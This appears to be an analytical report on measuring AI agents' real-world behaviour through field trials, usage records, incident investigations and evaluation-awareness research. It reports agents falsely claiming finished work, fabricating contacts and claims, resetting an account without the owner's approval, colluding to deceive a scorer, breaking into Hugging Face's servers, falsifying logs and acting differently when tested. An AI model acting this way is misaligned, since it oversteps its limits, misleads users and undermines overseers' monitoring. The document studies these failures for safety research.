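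The study describes eleven cases. In the first, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. The agent later revealed that it had a secret, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and after more pressure it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. The researcher had no authority over the account, and the owner never approved the reset. A tester who counted requests for permission would still give the agent credit for asking before a drastic step.

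In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. For example, an agent might say it had deleted confidential information that anyone with access could still read. The agents also sometimes protected their owners. They answered routine emails themselves but referred suspicious ones to the owner, and some of the researchers' attacks failed.

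These cases do not provide a failure rate, which would require the number of attempts. The researchers improvised, following up whatever looked promising, and the same eleven failures could have come from 50 attempts or 5,000. Shapira and colleagues say that they wanted to establish that the vulnerabilities exist, for which a single counterexample is enough. However, the counterexamples come from a particular set-up, in which the researchers deliberately let untrusted people write to an agent directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. Many owners may ignore the same advice, but a laboratory trial cannot show how many.

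The agents also did surprisingly little unprompted. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, and an agent can schedule its own tasks. The six agents rarely used either feature and mostly waited for detailed instructions. When one was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered, and people spent several days refining the instruction. A test that sends an agent one email and grades the reply would not reveal these repeated replies.

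### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

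Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models, had a customer database and could see what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes, which is plausible because they addressed Claudius's habit of immediately quoting a low price. But the company also changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and the staff who bought from the shop had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier customers, but it is impossible to tell how much from a single shop.

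Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite the manager.

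Some problems appeared only because the agents ran continuously. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". Others arose only when a customer made a request that few test designers would have thought of. For example, one engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

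The shop then moved to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. According to a first-person account in Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, Claudius kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of employees could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced that everything was free. It gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000.

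The number of customers alone can produce this difference, even if the agent behaves the same way towards each one, because small chances add up over customers as they do over the steps of a run. If each customer independently has a 5% chance of talking the agent into a giveaway, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% with five customers and 97% with seventy. Customers in a shared channel can also copy what worked for others, so the real attempts were not independent. A pilot with a few well-behaved users is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave after a public launch.

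*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs moved on to AI-run stores and cafes within a year of the first shop. One of these is Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. In the first two weeks, Luna hired staff but mishandled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

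People have helped run all of these shops, although Lichtenberg describes the original idea as a business with no human input. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) notes that people greet the customers and restock the shelves at Andon Market. Anthropic found that people in the office shops also had to get the agents out of awkward dealings with customers. A shop's profit therefore reflects the work of both the agent and the people helping it.

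### Months in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents more freedom and runs them for longer. Each agent has a computer, internet access and access to a group chat, and the organisers set a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity or holding an event. AI Village's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) covers 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. The agents raised about $2,000 and brought 23 people to an event in a park. They also recruited 39 participants for an experiment, but their design had no control group.

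False statements were common and sometimes spread. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents agreed that it existed, and all of them wasted more than eight hours on it. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained made-up claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also invented many of the addresses.

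The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about 6 per 10,000 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did. This count excludes most of the false claims the organisers describe, which came without any stated intention. For example, o3 often filled a gap with placeholder data and later treated the data as real. A monitor that checks only for stated intent would miss such cases.

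Memory caused failures that an hour-long test could hardly reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, recorded the misclicks as system faults, and then treated the next misclick as another fault. It spent two weeks writing as though it were trapped and published a plea for help. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents there were only talking to themselves. When it later condensed its memory, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) traced the warning back to the note in the older file.

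The Village has only one instance of each model, so nobody knows whether another instance of Gemini would have behaved the same way. The group setting also makes it hard to tell what each model can do. When the organisers gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

Better agents do not always get better results in the field. The 2026 fundraiser brought in $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total, although the newer agents built several websites and a promotional video. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a change in the donors. In 2025, people could join the chat, and those who followed along gave most of the money. By 2026, the chat was closed to people and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also advertised mostly to other agents. The amount raised depended heavily on the audience, and because the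 novelty of the first fundraiser cannot be repeated, the organisers cannot separate the audience's effect from that of the agents' ability.

The organisers of AI Village stepped in when agents gave up, when agents were about to mislead the participants in their experiment about payment, and after agents had sent strangers unwanted email, though *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role as set-up only. By August 2026, AI Village was running 27 agents in the main village and 11 in a side village open to people. If both villages received the same goals and models, comparing them would help show how human company affects the agents.

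Most people who dealt with these agents were researchers, colleagues or fans of the project. A June 2026 trial, described in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, was a little closer to ordinary life. It gave personal agents to participants in a month-long gathering in California, where hundreds of people lived together. But the gathering was about technology and science, so participants may have been unusually willing to experiment with an agent.

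### What people let agents do

Usage records avoid much of this selection because the people in them have their own reasons for using an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Here Anthropic can see each call and its context, but cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same run.

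In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though this threshold has since fallen somewhat. Small risks per step add up over such long turns. These turns are rare, but there are about a thousand of them in every million.

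Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The more frequent interruptions make that more likely than neglect, but the comparison is partly between different people. Everyone in this analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a person with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent act without approval. Anthropic points out that they may also give it harder tasks, which alone would lead to more interruptions.

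The agent often stopped on its own. On the hardest tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add or correct technical information | 32% |
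| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

These figures cover only the times the agent stopped, so they do not show how often it should have stopped but carried on. For example, the table includes an agent that asks for a missing password but not one that searches private files for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures also do not show whether the agent's questions were necessary.

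A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the sampled tool calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Actions that seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the total. Nearly half of all calls concerned software engineering, where people can test the result before they rely on it. The records are therefore less useful for understanding agents in medicine or finance.

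Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It compares the longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, since one is the agent's working time and the other is a person's. The company's internal data provide better support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Anthropic's staff may be unusually good at directing the agent because their company makes it.

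A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. This averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the data are better suited to comparing people than to tracking how one person's habits change.

Other companies have published less that allows a comparison. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines activity logs with productivity measures from GitHub. It defines a turn as everything between two human inputs and focuses on the longest turns, much as Anthropic does. But its logs also come from Claude Code, so it provides little evidence about other agents. In earlier work cited by Anthropic, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company, and found that people mainly used it for productivity and learning. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, described earlier, measure how much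 work agents complete, not how often people approve or stop them.

### Who is writing on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network intended only for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira and colleagues. Because nobody designed it as an experiment, it is attractive as evidence of what agents do among themselves. But registration does not show that an agent is active, that it is independent of the others, or that no person writes its posts.

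ClawPrint, a much smaller blogging platform for agents, had 37 writers and 187,460 comments when Tekofsky described it, but a single Claude Opus agent from the AI Village had written 187,270 of those comments. An analysis of the comments would therefore describe almost entirely that agent's behaviour, not how the 37 agents interacted.

Human involvement also distorts the evidence. A person can write a post and publish it under an agent's name, tell an agent what to post, or give it a personality that makes certain posts likely. Only the first is strictly fake, but neither of the first two shows what the agent would have written unprompted. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely acted without instructions, and they ran on OpenClaw, the kind of scaffold many personal agents use. This gives some reason to suspect that people prompted many of the posts that look spontaneous.

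Even a small share of human posts can make up much of what readers see. Suppose people write 500 of 10,000 posts, and 10% of their posts become popular, compared with 0.5% of the agents' posts. People will then have written 50 popular posts and agents about 48. That is about half of the popular posts from people who wrote only 5% of the total, and journalists and researchers are most likely to quote popular posts.

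The timing of posts can partly show whether an agent or a person wrote them. An agent that posts only when its scaffold wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person posts in bursts and sleeps. This check is imperfect because a person can schedule posts and an agent can respond to a prompt at any hour. A stronger method is for researchers to deploy their own agents and keep the full trajectories, including everything people told the agents. If a person plants a message designed to spread, like those Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the post itself is not evidence of how agents behave, but the responses of the researchers' agents may show whether such a message works.

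### When nothing has happened in 3,000 runs

Field trials can show that something happens, but people often want assurance that it does not. Suppose a developer observes 3,000 independent runs and never sees an agent delete data without permission. If the chance per run is p, the chance of seeing no case in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

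(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a deletion, the upper limit on the deletion rate, p, is about 0.1%. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were at that limit, a company that ran the agent a million times could face about 1,000 deletions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the developer would notice every case. If the 3,000 runs consist of 60 tasks repeated 50 times each, and whether the agent commits the act depends entirely on the task, the developer has only 60 independent observations and the limit rises to about 4.9%. If the monitor catches only half of the cases, the limit for 3,000 independent runs doubles to 0.2%. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so trials with polite customers, however many, would not have revealed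 what Claudius did with a newsroom.

Usage records can cover a large number of actions, but that number can give false comfort when harm is counted per run. A random sample of a million tool calls without a single deletion would put the upper limit on the deletion rate at about three per million calls. But if every run has 500 calls, a million calls amount to only 2,000 runs. If each affected run contained one deletion, up to 0.15% of runs could be affected, which is a higher limit than 3,000 clean runs would give.

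### Who can see the records

A model's developer sees what customers send to the model and what it returns, but often little else. Anthropic cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, or whether a person later reviews the agent's work. It suspects that many of the riskiest actions in its sample were security tests. The customer knows these things but sees only its own agents. Outside researchers usually see neither the developer's records nor the customer's.

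Privacy limits what even the developer can learn. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them, and the researchers validated its labels against internal data where they could. To protect customers, the published results also leave out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers or calls. This can hide the rare acts that matter most for safety. An act missing from the results may still have happened, so its absence cannot be the starting point for the rare-event calculation.

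Field trials are far more open. *Agents of Chaos* links to raw logs, and anyone can read the AI Village's chats and the agents' memories. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for outsiders to study the Village's data. The most accessible evidence comes from a few dozen agents in staged settings, while companies hold most of what has been recorded about everyday use.

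Proposals for a public science of model behaviour aim to narrow this gap with shared tests. Specialists, such as nurses or accountants, would help build realistic environments, and researchers would run every developer's models through them as new versions appear. The results would be comparable across developers, which those in company reports rarely are. The transcripts would be open, so outsiders could notice behaviour the original team had not thought to measure, challenge a judge's labels and rerun the test with one part changed. Researchers would still need the usage records to decide which environments resemble real use.

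Anthropic recommends that companies work together on ways to link separate requests into sessions without exposing the people behind them. Outsiders could also get some answers without seeing any conversations, by precisely defining an act, such as deleting a database without permission, and asking a company to count how often it occurs. The company would publish the count, the number of runs it searched and the share of known cases that its classifier detects. A count reveals much less about a customer than a description of what the customer's agent was doing. But the company would benefit from a low count, so an independent auditor would need enough access to check it.

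## Investigations of real incidents

An incident gives outsiders a specific reason to ask for records that companies usually keep private. In one case, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Anthropic describes as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. The post shows that an agent can publish such an attack outside a laboratory, but an investigator would need the record of the agent's steps and the owner's instructions to find out whether a person encouraged it.

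Investigators work backwards from something that happened, so they can uncover a combination of causes that nobody would have thought to build into a test. But because they see the incident only once, they can't tell how often the same conditions would lead to the same result, or whether removing one condition would have prevented it. An experiment can answer both questions, but only for the conditions it includes.

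In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test when the attack began, but they broke into real servers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

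### From an impossible task to a message board

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and was told to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, only by exploiting that flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, roughly 30–40% according to ExploitGym's developers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model.

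OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a message asking others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

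No model had solved 22% of the tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This suggests that impossible tasks were a major reason agents joined the board, but agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer joined more often. Stopping every agent after the same amount of work could separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of working longer.

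Agents had built a similar board before. In May, during training, one left a note in the same service asking for a missing file, and others began to communicate this way. After heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the old messages. The agents that launched on 7 July therefore had no old messages to read, yet the first new ones appeared within a day, so the idea must have come from the models or the situation rather than from old notes. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

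The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares alone don't show which model was more prone to join, because they also reflect how many agents ran on each.

### Organisers, recruits and objectors

The agents worked out their flags within hours. But they had read ExploitGym's paper and expected an automated scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags for full marks.

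One agent with a large budget had the same task as the agent that founded the board. It took over the founder's notes and became the main organiser. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents recruited volunteers or looked after shared tools, and they developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. These conventions did not always help. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

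The agents searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent gained access to private data there and another confirmed the method. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 90% figure covers only the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. In all, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

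Agents also deferred to the board when it held them back. One asked for consent to email a researcher about a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as manipulation of a person outside the test, and the first dropped the plan. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe a single agent that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting people, but none did. Some wrote that they had no way to reach anyone, so they might have raised the alarm if they had been given a tool for reporting problems.

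### How much did the volunteers give up?

Some experiments on the scorer could ruin an agent's own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take the risk for the others. One volunteer's transcript ended right after its experiment, and the board then carried a warning to others not to repeat it.

Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen a flag that they believed would disqualify them. Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing, and its experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chance of each of N other agents by g. If the agent values another's success at w times its own, it should volunteer when

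w × N × g > q.

If 300 other agents each gain 0.1 percentage points, N × g is 0.3. An agent with a 1% chance of passing then needs a w of only about 0.03 to volunteer. An agent with a 50% chance needs a w of about 1.7, which means valuing another agent's success more than its own.

The sacrifices of agents that expected to fail are therefore weak evidence of strong loyalty. One agent that still hoped to pass removed a script that would have given the others information about the scorer, because the script might have spoiled its own task. Another had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero.

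### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
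| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report still gives this motive. In the labelled sample, about 60% of agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Either motive would fit reward-seeking, in which an agent pursues a high score by any means that works.

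OpenAI found support for the reward-seeking explanation in its training records. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common during part of the research model's training. But reward-seeking does not easily explain why agents gave away discoveries that could no longer help their own score.

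Training to work in teams could explain this better. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which take assignments and return results through an official tool. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging grew out of this training. One of its researchers suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents' collaboration training might explain why they followed requests on the board. Many took up a share of the work with little deliberation, as a subagent would. But obedience cannot be the whole explanation, because only 25 of the 100 labelled agents joined to carry out an assignment.

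Persuasion probably mattered more for the sacrifices than for the attack. Recruiters reminded hesitant agents of their promises and of the hundreds they could help. Participation in the attack, by contrast, rose after an agent confirmed that the method worked, which gave the others a practical reason to join.

The agents may also have imitated the human solidarity common in their training data. They referred to "peers" and "the collective" and called some of their actions altruistic. This wording is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing might describe any cooperation this way. This explanation has the least direct support of the four.

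The agents may also have been confused. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes cases in which apparent misconduct disappeared once researchers clarified the instructions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was told to use only one tool and broke that rule when the tool was corrupted, but it obeyed after researchers told it what to do if the tool failed. The agents in the July incident often wrote that the attack was out of scope, so they understood that, but they may still have been unsure whether a message from another agent counted as an instruction.

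### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could restart an agent many times from the moment before it joined the attack or volunteered, and change one thing.

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | State that the agent's score is already final | The agent loses interest in the scorer |
| Training as a subagent | Give the same facts without an assignment | The agent does less work for others |
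| Persuasion | Keep the request but remove the appeals and reminders | The agent volunteers less often |
| Imitated solidarity | Describe the others as ordinary programs | The agent stops helping them |

The last result would be ambiguous, because an agent trained to work with other agents might also ignore ordinary programs. Comparing the model before and after its collaboration training would help. If the earlier version already made sacrifices for other agents, that training could not be the original cause.

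OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Replays could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a change that does not affect that model might still affect the research model.

### An AI model as the investigator's reader

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. People could not read them all in the time available, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with credits worth about $400,000. They checked samples but often had to rely on the model's conclusions.

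GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes in the investigation. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one figure, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run some of the attacking agents, so it was judging copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but doubt that they would have detected them. Adding transcripts that contain known misconduct to the material would show how much a model misses, and a model from another developer could repeat the most important searches.

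The records were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents had made the log show false actions or results. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests that seemed meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither explains the difference.

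More complete data changed the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, which it later estimated contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. Wijk and colleagues discovered the falsified entries only on their third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To test that set's coverage, they had the model trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and it found a likely author for 99. This sample alone implies, with 95% confidence, that at least about 95% of the messages have an author in the set.

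### The conditions of the test

OpenAI removed the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with almost any request. The missing filters may explain why nothing stopped the agents, but they don't explain why the agents formed a collective.

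OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents and had not yet extended this monitoring to research tests like this one. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But better detection alone may not have been enough. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

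After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The investigation could not have shown this effect, but the experiments do not show whether the scaffold or the instructions caused it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reflects well on the company's products.

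### Counting incidents

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were separate from the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with access to the live internet, or 8% of runs (95% interval about 4% to 15%, if the runs were independent). Spread at random, the 19 actions would have affected about 18 runs, so an agent that took one such action was more likely to take another. A testing institute chooses its models and tasks for what they may reveal, so the 8% figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

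METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) analyses 44 incidents of misalignment. About 25 involved deception, and 5 included actions that could fool users even on closer inspection. Wiblin notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic collaborated on the research, which gave METR access to cases that outsiders rarely see.

But the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Successful deception is hard to notice, but deception is more likely to seem worth reporting once discovered. If deceptive incidents are about five times as likely as others to enter the catalogue, a true share of 20% would produce 25 cases out of 44. If they are a third as likely, the same count would imply a true share of 80%. METR's finding that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating is easier to interpret, because the total number of successful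 runs is known.

### Looking for root causes

METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two groups of questions for investigators. The first covers the incident itself, including which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

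The August investigation was the narrower kind. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and write that they disclosed anything important that OpenAI removed. They also acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has, and suggested that legislation could require it.

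Such access would let outsiders check OpenAI's evidence about training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over the course of a training run. If the later tasks were harder or more often broken, the rate could have risen even if the model's tendency to probe had not. To test this, investigators could give the same tasks to versions of the model saved at different points in training. They could then repeat part of the training without rewarding the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour did not develop, that would be good evidence that the rewards had caused it.

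## How well tests predict behaviour in deployment

A test predicts an agent's behaviour in deployment only if the agent, the situation and how the agent interprets the situation are similar enough in both. OpenAI's reruns of ExploitGym suggest that the original test may have poorly predicted how OpenAI's commercial products behave.

Testers can use the deployed scaffold, but they often choose extreme situations on purpose. When OpenAI stress-tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned against taking the results as directly representative of misbehaviour in the real world. The agent's reading of the situation is the hardest of the three to control. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If the agent believes this in a share a of runs, and commits some act at rate r_T when it believes it and r_R when it does not, then

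overall rate = a × r_T + (1 − a) × r_R.

Suppose the online shop's agent searches private files for a password in 2% of the runs it believes are tests (r_T) and 20% of the others (r_R). If it believes 80% of a tester's runs are tests, the tester measures a rate of 5.6%. If it believes only 5% of its deployment runs are tests, the rate in deployment is 19.1%. Test awareness does not distort the prediction if r_T and r_R are equal, a property called evaluation invariance.

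The formula leaves out agents that know they are in a test but are wrong about its consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The harm was real, but the cases are weak evidence of what Claude would do if it knew the systems belonged to somebody.

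### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to look for statements about testing in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to score such statements in the output of six open-weight models. This method misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Researchers at OpenAI study a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the story of the task. They found that it increased in o3 and newer models during parts of the training that improves capabilities. The increase also appeared in games and capability tests, so it is not just a response to scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

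A tester can also ask the model whether it is in a test. The same question has to be asked in real conversations for comparison, because a model that always answers yes will be right about every test. If it answers yes in 90% of tests and 60% of real conversations, only the 30-point difference shows that it can tell them apart. The question may also introduce the idea of a test into the model's context.

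A third method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers often average them over test prompts and over ordinary prompts, then subtract:

v = average activation on tests − average activation on ordinary prompts.

The further a new prompt's activations lie in the direction v, the more the model's internal state resembles its state during tests. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to the activations or subtracting it, which is called steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws its ordinary prompts from real user conversations and its tests from collections such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether models give truthful answers. A direction found this way could partly reflect the difference between quiz questions and chats, as well as the difference between tests and ordinary use. Quiz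 questions from real users would help to separate these differences.

Anthropic uses a judge and signals from inside the model to identify when treating a situation as a test affects a model's choices. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) examines these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

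The missing information could change the estimated rate of misconduct considerably. If 1% of all transcripts contain misconduct and none of it is in the 43%, the rate in the remaining transcripts is about 1.8%. The rate without awareness could be much higher still if the model mainly recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise be most likely to misbehave.

### Changing what the agent believes

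To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task fixed. METR did something close to this with GPT-5 in 2025 by planting false labels in some tasks. According to METR's report, as quoted by Ivanov, GPT-5 refused more often when the label described a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the labels in its final answers. A label that gives the desired behaviour also hints at what to do, so this result does not isolate the effect of believing that a test is under way.

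*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model built to show evaluation awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. A sentence about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering worked less well than these sentences. Because the model was built for this purpose, the experiment is better evidence about ways of changing awareness than about how ordinary models behave.

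Making a model less likely to say it is being tested may not remove its awareness of the test. When Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned tests less often, but its unspoken awareness of them apparently changed little. A tester who relied on the model's statements would have underestimated that awareness.

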